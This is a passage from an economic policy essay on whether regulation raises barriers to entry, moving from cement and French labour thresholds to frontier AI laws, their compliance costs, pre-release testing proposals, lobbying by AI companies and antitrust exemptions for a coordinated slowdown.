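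The Regulatory Review's *Estimating the Impact of Regulation on Business* lists three causes that Trebbi and colleagues think may shape this curve: fixed costs, rules that vary with a firm's size, and uneven enforcement. Small firms are exempt from many rules, and inspectors may visit them less. As a firm grows, it loses these advantages and its compliance share rises. Beyond a certain size, it can spread its fixed costs over more workers, and the share falls again. An exemption for the smallest firms can therefore leave the heaviest burden on middle-sized ones, which are more likely to threaten the market leader.

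The smallest firms may bear more of the burden than the curve suggests. The estimates are based on wages, so they leave out fees for outside lawyers and accountants. Trebbi and colleagues cite surveys in which outside advisers accounted for only 2.8 per cent of compliance costs in finance and 8.7 per cent in manufacturing, but these are averages, and a firm with five employees is more likely to hire an accountant by the hour than to employ a compliance officer. The estimates also leave out the cost of waiting for approval. The data cover only existing firms, so they cannot show how many people decided not to start a firm.

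### Cement after the 1990 Clean Air Act amendments

Compliance spending can also be a poor measure of how a rule affects competition. Cement is heavy and cheap, so trucking it far is expensive, and a few plants usually supply each region. The 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act tightened the environmental rules for cement plants. Ryan (2012), in *The Costs of Environmental Regulation in a Concentrated Industry*, estimated how the amendments affected this market.

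He was looking for an effect of sunk costs, which are costs a firm cannot recover. A new plant may need environmental studies, permits and equipment before it can sell anything. Owners of existing plants have already paid to enter, so a higher entry cost protects them from new competitors.

The Cournot model shows how large the effect can be. Suppose S, the size of a region's market, is $900 million over the life of a plant. Two plants would each earn 900/3², or $100 million, before fixed costs. With a third plant, each would earn 900/4², or about $56 million. If a new plant costs $50 million, someone will build it. Now suppose a rule adds $10 million to the cost of a new plant and costs each existing plant $5 million. The third plant would now cost $60 million and lose money, so nobody would build it.

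| | Estimate based on compliance spending | Full effect in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Each existing plant | Loses $5 million | Gains $39 million |
| Cement buyers | No effect | Lose $53 million |

The usual estimate of a rule's cost adds up what firms spend to comply. In this example the total is $10 million, all of it assigned to the existing plants. The estimate omits the loss to buyers, who pay more because the third plant never opens, and it counts the existing plants' owners as losing money when they actually gain.

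In Ryan's much more detailed model, firms decide each year whether to enter, leave or change their capacity while anticipating their rivals' decisions. He first estimated how firms had made these decisions, then calculated which costs would have made the decisions profitable. He found that the amendments had significantly increased the sunk cost of entry, which cost firms and their customers between $810 million and $3.2 billion. As in the example, an estimate based only on compliance spending would have left out the loss to consumers and wrongly shown incumbents as losers.

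That range is wide, and the result depends on how well Ryan's model describes cement companies' behavior. He inferred the rise in entry costs by comparing decisions before and after 1990, so anything else that made new plants harder to build could have affected his estimate. The loss also covers only the cement market and excludes the health benefits of cleaner air, which could be much larger, so the study does not show that the amendments were a mistake.

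As with the 1962 drug amendments, the established firms' gain is not evidence that they sought the rules. To limit the damage to competition, Congress could have tried to make permits for new plants faster or cheaper to get without allowing more pollution.

### Staying below a size threshold

Many French labour laws, such as the requirement to set up a works council to represent staff, apply only to firms with at least 50 employees. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, used data on French firms from 1995 to 2007 to measure what these laws cost.

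Many French firms stop just short of 50 employees. Without the threshold, the number of firms should fall smoothly with size, with slightly fewer firms at 50 employees than at 49. Garicano and colleagues combined the observed firm sizes with a model in which better managers run larger firms, and calculated how costly the laws must be to make so many firms stop growing. They found that the laws cost as much as a 2.3 per cent tax on labour.

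Even a small tax of this kind would make the fiftieth worker expensive to hire, because it would then apply to the firm's whole wage bill. If each worker costs €40,000 a year, the tax on 50 workers is €46,000, so the fiftieth worker costs the firm €86,000.

The threshold does protect small firms, and an earlier version of Garicano and colleagues' study found that they gain the most. The laws make larger firms hire fewer people, which pushes wages down, so small firms get cheaper workers without having to comply. Workers lose most, and large firms lose less. The earlier version put the total loss below 1 per cent of GDP if wages can fall freely, but above 5 per cent if they cannot, because more people are then out of work. Some of the gap above 50 may exist only on paper, since an owner can split a business in two or use temporary staff.

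The rules help small firms at the expense of large ones, which is the opposite of what critics of regulation usually fear. But a firm that stays at 49 employees to avoid the rules is unlikely to become a serious rival to a large one. A threshold can therefore keep many small firms in business and still protect the market leader from the few that would have grown.

American rules for listed companies provide a second test. Many of them apply only when a company's public float, the value of the shares held by outside investors, exceeds a threshold. Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2024), in *Regulatory Costs of Being Public*, found that unusually many companies stayed just below three such thresholds. Staying below can be costly because the company may have to borrow instead of selling shares. For a company that only just prefers to stay below, this cost is about equal to the cost of complying, so the number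 of extra companies just below a threshold can be used to estimate the cost of the rule.

Disclosure and internal governance rules together cost the median listed company 4.1 per cent of its market value. The method measures costs most directly for companies close to a threshold, so applying the result to other companies requires further assumptions. Bunching may also change over time. After the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 tightened the rules on company accounts, companies bunched below its $75 million threshold mainly until 2009 and hardly at all from 2010 to 2015. They may have found cheaper ways to comply.

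The costs deter private companies from listing more than they push listed companies to leave the stock market. Ewens and colleagues think this is because companies pay some of the costs up front and cannot recover them, much like the entry costs in cement. They found that regulation explains only a small part of the long fall in the number of listed companies, though many American executives and investors have blamed it for the decline. The rules are still expensive enough to make companies limit their own size.

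## Frontier AI laws: whom they cover and what they cost

The first frontier AI laws set their thresholds by the compute used to train a model and, in the United States, also by the developer's revenue, whereas French labour laws use the number of employees. Frontier AI was already concentrated before these laws existed, so the relevant question is how much they add to the cost of training.

### Why so few companies train frontier models

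A developer pays a large fixed cost to train a model and then a small cost each time someone uses it. The same model can write code, plan a holiday and check a contract, so the developer can spread the fixed cost over many kinds of customer. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) concludes that these economies of scale and scope push the market towards concentration.

A study summarised in Economic Policy's *AI monopolies* cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the computing for Google's Gemini Ultra cost $130 million in 2023. An earlier draft of the study gave $650 million for Gemini, so such figures are rough. Epoch also found that the cost of the largest training runs was growing by a factor of two to three each year. If that continued, the largest runs of 2026 cost between $1.0 billion ($130 million × 2³) and $3.5 billion ($130 million × 3³).

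Chips, staff and data are also hard to get. Nvidia had 98 per cent of the market for data-centre graphics chips, by one estimate from early 2024. Researchers prefer employers with plenty of compute, so a newcomer often has to pay extra to hire them away from the leading companies. Google, Meta and xAI can train on data from their own platforms. Companies that started early gathered much of their data before websites began blocking data-collecting software. By 2024, 79 per cent of American news sites had blocked OpenAI's.

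In the Cournot model, the number of firms depends on the ratio of market size to fixed cost. Korinek and Vipra point out that both are growing quickly in AI, and they cannot tell which will grow faster. If the fixed cost triples in a year while the market doubles, a market with room for nine firms has room for seven a year later.

At the end of 2023, ChatGPT accounted for 39 per cent of spending on generative AI, and Microsoft's products, which ran on the same OpenAI models, accounted for another 30 per cent. OpenAI has since lost much of that lead. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated that in 2025 Anthropic received 40 per cent of what businesses spent on access to language models, OpenAI 27 per cent and Google 21 per cent. Those three shares alone give a Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) of 2,770 (1,600 + 729 + 441), which counts as highly concentrated. The Institute for Security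 and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five frontier developers.

These few companies have competed hard. By November 2024, 16 developers had models better than the original GPT-4, which had been well ahead of its rivals a year earlier. Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023, and within 17 months it had one of the three leading models. Korinek and Vipra take this as a sign that anyone willing to spend enough can enter. They also report that prices barely covered the cost of running the models.

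Cheap open-weight models are better evidence that companies can enter the market without a fortune. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, reported spending only about $6 million on the training run behind R1, its January 2025 model. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, says the full cost, including hundreds of experiments, seems to have been much higher. But the estimate for Gemini also leaves out experiments, so DeepSeek's run was cheap by the same measure. Followers can learn from what the leaders publish and train on the outputs of the leaders' models. They can then sell last year's capabilities at a low price, which limits what the leaders can charge, but developing the most advanced models remains expensive.

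Korinek and Vipra also worry that a developer with the best model can use it to build the next one faster, and might eventually pull so far ahead that nobody could catch up. This could happen even without regulation.

### What the laws require, and of whom

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act follows in January 2027. Both define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOP). The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth as much.

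| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Revenue threshold for the main duties | $500 million | $500 million | None |
| Main duties | Publish and follow a safety framework | The same, and register with the state | Evaluate models, reduce risks, keep models secure |
| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
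| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

California and New York both require a safety framework that explains how a company identifies and reduces catastrophic risks and protects its model weights. A risk is catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do $1 billion of damage, for example if a model helped someone make a biological weapon. Gluck notes in *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act* that neither law prescribes particular tests. A company can put much of the required information in the documents it already publishes with each model. New York makes large developers share the cost of the office that supervises them.

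Some companies below SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold still have duties under the law, although Amodei said it exempts them completely. A company below the threshold that trains a model above 10²⁶ FLOP must publish a basic report on it, report serious incidents and not retaliate against whistleblowers. It is exempt from the safety framework requirement, and California's fines for breaking the publication and reporting rules apply only to large developers.

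Developers rarely disclose their training compute, so the exact number of companies the laws cover is uncertain. Using Epoch AI's estimates from May 2026, CSIS counted three models above 10²⁶ FLOP, two from xAI and one from OpenAI, and concluded that SB 53 would cover only those two companies. That is probably too few, because all three models date from 2025 and the count omits Anthropic, which has published a framework to comply with SB 53. The true number is more likely about five, if the other frontier developers have also crossed the threshold.

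CSIS counted around fifteen more models between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP, so the EU's stricter duties apply to about 18 models. Fewer companies are covered, because several have more than one such model. The European AI Office can also apply the stricter duties to a model trained with less compute if it considers the model dangerous enough. Developers must write technical documentation and have a copyright policy for models above a lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP.

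The EU gives smaller developers less relief than the two states do. It lets small companies comply in simpler ways and exempts many open-weight models from some paperwork, but not those with systemic risk. As under the GDPR, the maximum fine is larger relative to revenue for small firms. A developer with €30 million in annual revenue could be fined up to €15 million, half of that revenue.

The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to meeting the Act's requirements, calls for outside evaluators. A developer does not need them if its model is similar to one already known to be safe, or if it cannot find suitable experts. An established developer is more likely to have a similar earlier model, much as Boeing could update the 737 under its old certificate.

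### Compliance cost and training cost

There are few good estimates of what these laws cost developers. The closest official figure is for a rule the US Commerce Department proposed under President Biden, which would have required developers of advanced models to report to the government every quarter. Rinehart (2025) reports in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* that the department expected compliance to take 5,000 hours a year in total for up to 15 companies. If there were 15, each would need about 333 hours a year, which would cost about $33,500 at the $100.61 an hour that California's economists used for lawyers.

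Industry groups said the estimate was far too low. Peko Wan, who runs a cryptocurrency payments company, guessed that the rule would cost $570,000 to $815,500 a year. Her company does not train frontier models, so her guess is weak evidence, but it is useful as a high figure.

Rinehart also asked three language models to estimate the hours as if they were compliance officers. Claude's estimate was 1,140 hours for the first year, Grok's was 380 and ChatGPT's was 280. Rinehart concludes that the models consistently predicted much higher costs than officials did, although ChatGPT's figure was below the official one. The estimates differ by a factor of four and nobody compared them with what a real company spent, so they are little help in deciding whether the official estimate was wrong.

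For comparison, the researchers Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler estimate that a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP cost about $70 million in 2024. At that rate, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would cost about $7 million. The last row of the table uses a hypothetical safety team of 50 people who cost $400,000 each, because the first two estimates cover only writing reports and not the testing they describe.

| Yearly compliance cost | Share of a $7 million run | Share of a $70 million run | Share of a $1 billion run |
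|---|---|---|---|
| $33,500 | 0.5% | 0.05% | 0.003% |
| $815,500 | 12% | 1.2% | 0.08% |
| $20 million | 286% | 29% | 2% |

For a company that spends $1 billion on training, even the $20 million would add only 2 per cent. In the Cournot model, raising the fixed cost by 2 per cent lowers n + 1 by only about 1 per cent. A company just above the EU's threshold could have real difficulty. It would not hire 50 people, but even a few lawyers and testers could noticeably raise the cost of a $7 million training run. The American revenue threshold largely prevents this problem. For a company with $500 million in revenue, $20 million is 4 per cent of sales, and the company may already be paying for much of that testing.

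### Where the 17 per cent comes from

People arguing about the EU Act often use a much higher figure, claiming that the Act adds 17 per cent to the cost of AI. The figure comes from a 2021 study by the research institute CEPS and two consultancies for the European Commission. For an AI system that cost €170,000 to develop, they estimated that meeting the proposed requirements for high-risk systems would cost €29,277. High-risk systems include software that decides which students a school admits.

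Other writers soon applied the 17% figure more widely. DataGuidance's *Study for European Commission estimates AI regulation compliance to cost 17%* called it a share of total AI investment costs. Mueller wrote in *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years* that a smaller company using a high-risk system would face costs of up to €400,000. A Commission official told Tech Monitor that these costs were "largely overstated".

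*Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (CEPS, 2021) objected that Mueller's €31 billion figure seemed to apply the 17 per cent to all spending on AI. CEPS had assumed that only 10 per cent of systems would be high-risk, so the average cost would be 0.17 × 0.10, or 1.7 per cent. Even that would be too high, because the 17 per cent applies to a company that does not already meet any of the requirements, and most companies would check a system's accuracy without a law. The €400,000 was probably the sum of up to €330,000 to set up a quality management system and €71,400 a year to maintain it. A company that already had such a system would not have to pay the set-up cost.

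Mueller made one reasonable point in his defence, that the dispute depended on how many systems would count as high-risk (ITIF, *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’*, 2021). Voss, in *Request to review the Impact Assessment of the AI Act* (2022), questioned the assumption that 10 per cent would, because the definition was so broad. If a third of systems were high-risk, the average would rise to 5.7 per cent.

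Recent publications still use these figures. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) applies the 17 per cent to the development costs of "affected" AI, which is close to what CEPS meant. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (Marino and Lane, 2026) applies it to the total cost of an AI system, without that limit. Bonefeld's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* (2026) has the larger figure in its title.

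None of this concerns frontier developers. The 2021 proposal contained no rules for general-purpose models; the EU added those rules later. The 17 per cent figure might be relevant to a start-up that sells hiring software, but a frontier training run costs thousands of times as much as the system in the CEPS study.

### Proposals to test models before release

SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not require developers to get approval before releasing a model. Anthropic proposed stronger federal rules in June 2026, which Amodei compares to the FAA's rules for aircraft in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Outside experts would test every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over the AI, and automated research that could speed up the other three. These experts could work for a government agency or for private organisations authorised by the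 government. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that posed unacceptable risks.

A draft bill that Anthropic showed to members of Congress was narrower. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says the bill would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing over $1 billion of damage. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that this could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that Anthropic said it would revise the bill.

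The draft would also let developers pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. A developer could still choose the evaluator most likely to pass its model, as issuers of mortgage securities did with rating agencies.

Congress has several drafts of its own. A 269-page proposal called the Great American AI Act would have government-licensed auditors inspect frontier developers, with fines of $1 million per violation. An industry group objected that this could expose trade secrets, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the proposal applies only to companies with more than $50 million in revenue, so it would fully exempt some start-ups that still have duties under SB 53. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls the proposal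 the best federal framework yet, but thinks it would do more harm than good as written because it overrides so many state laws.

In July 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the central part of that proposal as the FRONTIER Act, as *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* reported. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares a revised version, which would set no binding federal safety standards, with two rival bills. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended harm that their models cause to third parties. All three bills would let the government block dangerous models, and none had become law by early December.

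### What approval would do to a newcomer

Suppose an established developer and a start-up each train a model for $70 million and spend $50 million a month on staff and computing. If approval takes three months, each spends another $150 million while it waits. The established developer can keep selling its previous model during that time, but the start-up may have nothing to sell and have to raise the $150 million from investors, which is more than twice what it spent on training.

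The model also loses value during the wait. In November 2024, each of the four leading developers had released or updated its best model within the previous three months. At that pace, a three-month review could leave a newcomer with an outdated model.

A newcomer might also wait longer than its rivals. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has voluntary agreements to test models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. In Carpenter's model of the FDA, an honest regulator approves familiar companies faster because it has less to learn about them. CAISI could favour these five in the same way, without any lobbying.

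Approval times would depend heavily on CAISI's staff. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that the agency would need enough people and tools to keep up with every frontier release. Because there are only about five developers to check, the institute thinks government testing could be faster and more independent than building a new industry of private assessors. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which supports the FRONTIER Act, prefers "a competitive market of independent verifiers", in a statement published by Capitol Releases. Competition could shorten the wait for approval, but it might also encourage developers to seek out lenient verifiers.

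If only frontier models need approval, the delay helps followers, who can keep releasing models while the leaders wait. If the compute threshold is fixed, followers gradually lose this advantage as their own compute grows. Korinek and Vipra report that the compute used for leading models grew by a factor of 4.1 a year. At that rate, a company using a tenth of the threshold would reach it in about 20 months.

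Compute has also become cheaper. Spending on it grew by a factor of only 3.09 a year, so the price of each operation fell by about 25 per cent annually. If that continues, the run that cost $70 million in 2024 will cost about $17 million in 2029. A threshold meant for the richest companies would then also cover much poorer ones, as Dean Ball warned.

Legislators can update the threshold or add a revenue test. California's technology department can recommend new definitions to the legislature, and New York's regulator can write its own rules. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends that policymakers be able to change what the threshold measures, as well as its level. They would need a new measure if better training methods made small models dangerous.

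A revenue test protects small companies but can miss dangerous ones. A start-up with $2 billion from investors and no sales could easily afford to comply with SB 53's main duties, but it would be exempt from them even if it had the most capable model in the world. A threshold based on spending would cover it, but would also cover companies that had spent most of their money on training and had little left for compliance.

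Liability can cost a small developer less than a large one, because a company cannot lose more than its assets. If a model has a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 billion of damage, the expected cost is $10 million for a large developer that can pay in full, but $2 million for a start-up with $200 million in assets. The start-up therefore has less reason to be careful, which is why a legislature might require insurance. An insurer would probably charge an unknown developer more than an established one. Business customers might also prefer a large supplier, because an injured person who could not collect from a bankrupt start-up might sue the customer.

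### Models that nobody can recall

A company that runs a closed model on its own servers can withdraw it if it turns out to be dangerous. The developer of an open-weight model can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. Ordering a withdrawal would therefore do little, and a regulator would have to find any serious danger before release. Carpenter's theory suggests that a regulator will wait longer when a mistake is hard to undo, so it might take more time over an open-weight model than over an equally capable closed one.

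The open-weight model could also face a harder test. The developer of a closed model can filter requests and ban users who try to misuse it. Someone who downloads a model can switch off the filters and retrain it to stop refusing, so an evaluator has to consider what it could do without any safeguards. Two models with the same abilities could then get different results because they pose different risks.

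Liability could be more of a problem for open-weight developers than for other small companies. A closed developer earns money from the uses that might get it sued, and can raise its price to cover the risk. An open-weight developer may earn nothing from most copies of its model and cannot monitor how people use them. If it had to pay for all the harm people did with those copies, it might stop releasing weights.

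SB 53 and the RAISE Act affect open-weight developers much less, because a developer can publish a safety framework and describe its model without controlling every copy. A law requiring developers to be able to shut down all copies would amount to a ban on open-weight models, but CSIS found no such requirement in the newer state bills.

Korinek and Vipra think open release is very useful for competition but accept that it would no longer be feasible if the models posed severe safety risks. Testing rules could then remove some of the cheapest alternatives to the leading companies' models. If customers switched to Chinese open-weight models, which an American regulator could not recall either, American open-weight developers would lose business and the public would still face much of the risk.

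## Who lobbied for which AI rules

Most of the largest AI companies have opposed binding safety rules or asked for weaker ones, whereas we would expect them to lobby for such rules if they wanted a barrier against competitors. Anthropic is the main exception, though it also tried to soften a bill before supporting it. The requests that look most like protection from competition were for permission for rival companies to slow down together and for limits on Chinese models.

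### California's first bill

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. By that summer it covered models that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to follow a written safety plan, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down.

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that the federal government should handle such risks. Anthropic offered its support only if Wiener dropped a proposed state agency and limited the state's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Wiener accepted much of this in August, and Amodei then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. Elon Musk also supported the bill, though it would have covered his company xAI.

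A company seeking protection from new competitors would have opposed the $100 million threshold, which exempted nearly every start-up. Anthropic left the threshold alone and worked to weaken enforcement, which is evidence against entry-barring capture. It is also some evidence of corrosive capture if the stronger enforcement would have protected the public.

Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, which invest in start-ups, opposed the bill too. Their main worry was that larger companies such as Meta might stop releasing the open-weight models many start-ups build on if they had to be able to shut down every copy. Wiener limited that duty to copies the developer still controlled, but the investors remained opposed. Andreessen Horowitz also owned shares in OpenAI, so its interests were not only those of challengers.

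Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting partly that it ignored smaller models, which might prove just as dangerous. The leading developers had instead objected to the duties the bill would have imposed.

### Later laws in America and Europe

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, left out the audits and the shutdown duty. Anthropic endorsed it in September 2025, and Andreessen Horowitz opposed it. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat a developer as complying with state law if it had signed the EU's Code of Practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI already had a federal agreement, so the proposal would have helped it more than a developer without one. The final law includes a narrow version of this proposal that applies only to incident reports.

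The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was stricter than the version Governor Kathy Hochul signed that December. The first version set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for repeat violations, and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version lowered the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million and dropped the ban. Technology companies and investors had lobbied against the bill, so the changes could be an example of corrosive capture. But Hochul also wanted to match California's law, so it is hard to tell how much the lobbying changed the bill.

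In 2022, OpenAI lobbied to keep general-purpose models such as GPT-3 from counting as high-risk under the EU's AI Act. *Time* reported this in June 2023, a month after Altman had asked the Senate for licensing. Wei and colleagues note that many companies that support AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private. Companies can also oppose a bill through a trade association rather than under their own names.

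Mistral, a French start-up founded in 2023, put some of the strongest pressure on the EU, lobbying against binding rules for general-purpose models. Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, was one of its advisers and shareholders. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing the binding rules with codes of conduct. The EU kept binding rules but treated many open-weight models more leniently. Two months after negotiators agreed on the AI Act, Microsoft announced an investment in Mistral, and some members of the European Parliament then wondered whose interests the start-up had represented.

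In July 2025 Mistral joined Airbus, ASML and other European companies in asking the EU to delay parts of the Act for two years. Mistral, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google later signed the Code of Practice, but Meta refused. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) says that successive drafts of the code became weaker until its protections for human rights were optional. Mistral's campaign shows that small firms can also seek weaker rules, so a start-up's opposition to a law does not prove that the law protects incumbents.

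### State laws and political money

In 2025 lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft supported a ten-year ban on state AI laws. Anthropic opposed it. CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency* reports that Dario Amodei, the company's CEO, argued that ten years was too long given how fast the technology was moving. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from a budget bill.

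Companies also argue that a single federal rule would be easier to follow than several state rules, as Bloomberg Law's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* (2026) reports. It would be easier for small companies as well as large ones. But a federal law can override state rules without replacing them with equally strong ones. The House proposal of June 2026 would have replaced state rules with federal reporting duties, and Representative Chip Roy, a conservative Republican, called overriding the states a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner.

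Federal disclosures show that Meta spent about $26 million on lobbying in 2025, while OpenAI and Anthropic spent about $3 million each. These totals cover every subject the companies lobbied on, so they overstate what Meta spent lobbying on AI rules. Donations to election groups are easier to classify as supporting or opposing AI regulation.

| Donor or group | Amount | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future, funded by Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others | $125 million raised in 2025 | Elect candidates who favour light national rules |
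| Meta | $65 million planned for 2026 | Elect state politicians friendly to AI |
| Anthropic | $20 million given in February 2026 | Support candidates who favour AI safeguards |

By early 2026, the groups seeking lighter rules had more than nine times as much money as Anthropic had given to the other side, which also had other donors. Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, the state legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress.

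Anthropic's support for regulation also has limits. Gold (2026), in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, reported that the company, long seen as the AI firm that promoted safety, had to defend its draft federal bill against critics who considered it too weak.

### What researchers have found

Wei and colleagues held their 17 interviews in January and February 2024, before most of these disputes. They did not approach anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose models. Most of the experts did not think the industry had captured American policy, though many were concerned about its influence. One of the three who discussed using rules against competitors said regulatory barriers to entry did not matter when a training run could cost a billion dollars.

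A former congressional staffer described a more plausible strategy, in which a large company asks lawmakers to require what it already does, so that only its competitors have to spend more. SB 53 partly fits, because it requires companies to publish safety policies, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were already doing. But the law exempts small companies from this requirement, so the competitors with more to do would be other large ones.

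The experts thought companies influenced policy mainly by shaping the debate, for example by warning that regulation would let China win an AI race. They raised this kind of influence in 15 of the 17 interviews and direct lobbying in 13. Wei and colleagues also cite a count in which 85 per cent of Washington lobbyists working on AI in 2023 were employed by industry.

Birhane and colleagues listed 27 ways in which companies might capture AI policy and found 249 examples in 100 news articles. They say their study does not measure how much capture occurs. The count depends on which stories journalists covered, with 75 of the articles coming from Reuters, and it includes violations and disputed readings of copyright, privacy and labour law, which may harm the public without changing any rule. The study is more informative about the arguments companies used. The three most common all favoured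 weaker rules: that regulation stifles innovation, that it creates red tape, and that the national interest requires restraint.

The philosopher Thomas Metcalf argued in 2025 that AI safety regulation is especially prone to capture. Laffont and Tirole's theory supports this worry, because developers know much more about their models than officials do.

Companies could exploit that advantage by flooding agencies with technical material. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for signs of this in 2,664 public comments on 40 federal requests for views on AI. They used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited. For comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than other groups. Universities, governments and civil society organisations cited significantly more research and legal material. Tran and colleagues found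 little support for the idea that public comments alone let industry capture regulators' information.

The study counts citations and does not test whether comments changed the final policy. Companies also have other ways to reach officials. Tech Policy Press (2026) describes reports that the White House sent draft safety standards to frontier developers for their views in July 2026. The public had not seen the draft by the end of the month.

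### Permission to slow down together

In June 2026 Anthropic's research institute said it would expect to slow or pause development if other leading developers verifiably did the same. The next month more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, asked the government to help build the tools for a slowdown (Fortune, 2026). In September Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. Altman and Musk responded favourably. Amodei also asked for an exemption from antitrust law, which normally forbids such agreements between competitors.

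A company that pauses alone may lose its lead to a less careful one. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, points out that a 2023 open letter asked every developer to pause for six months and none did, since none could be confident that the others would follow. An agreement with inspections could give them that confidence. But American courts usually treat an agreement between competitors to limit output as illegal, whatever its purpose. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected engineers' claim that they had to ban competitive bidding to protect public safety. Companies that lose such a case can owe three times the damage they caused.

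Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported on a lawsuit filed in September that claims the four companies coordinated to slow AI development and that this could harm paying subscribers.

The objection is that such an agreement could be profitable even if it did nothing for safety. Suppose five developers each earn $10 billion a year before training costs and each spends $6 billion on training to keep up with the others, leaving each with $4 billion. If they all stop training for a year and their customers stay, each keeps $10 billion, while customers miss out on better models. Developers that only wanted higher profits would therefore ask for the same agreement as those that feared a catastrophe.

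In September, Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust agencies, said that in his personal view, companies asking for both regulation and an antitrust exemption want "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge" (Godoy 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that companies had approached both Congress and regulators. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but he says that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow, and he objects to letting the industry regulate itself.

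A pause would not protect the leaders for long if other companies could keep developing models. Start-ups and Chinese developers would catch up, and the leaders' customers could leave. Investors might also object, because much of the value of AI-linked stocks depends on future models. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) put the share of the stock market tied to AI at roughly 40 per cent. The pause would become a lasting barrier only if it also held back followers, for example through a ban on foreign models or a limit that applied to every developer.

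### What the exemption bill would allow

In July, before Amodei's essay, U.S. Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), which would create two exemptions. The first lets companies share information and help each other against listed dangers, such as stolen models, biological weapons and the loss of control over an AI system. The second lets them agree to delay or limit the development, testing, use or release of AI to reduce those dangers. They would have to notify the Justice Department beforehand but would not need its approval.

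If someone sues, the bill requires the companies to prove that they acted in good faith and that reducing the danger was essentially their only purpose. The Attorney General can ask a court to stop an agreement if the companies cannot prove this, or if the agreement would probably make AI more dangerous overall.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which endorsed the bill, said the bill kept the safeguards against price-fixing and market allocation fully intact. The bill bars companies from using the information-sharing exemption to fix prices, divide markets or boycott anyone, but it does not repeat this ban for agreements to delay or limit AI. If one developer agreed not to release a model for biology and another agreed not to release one for cyber security, they might be reducing two real dangers, or they might be dividing the market. A court would have to judge their purpose. Customers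 and start-ups might not know there was anything to challenge, because the bill keeps the companies' notices secret.

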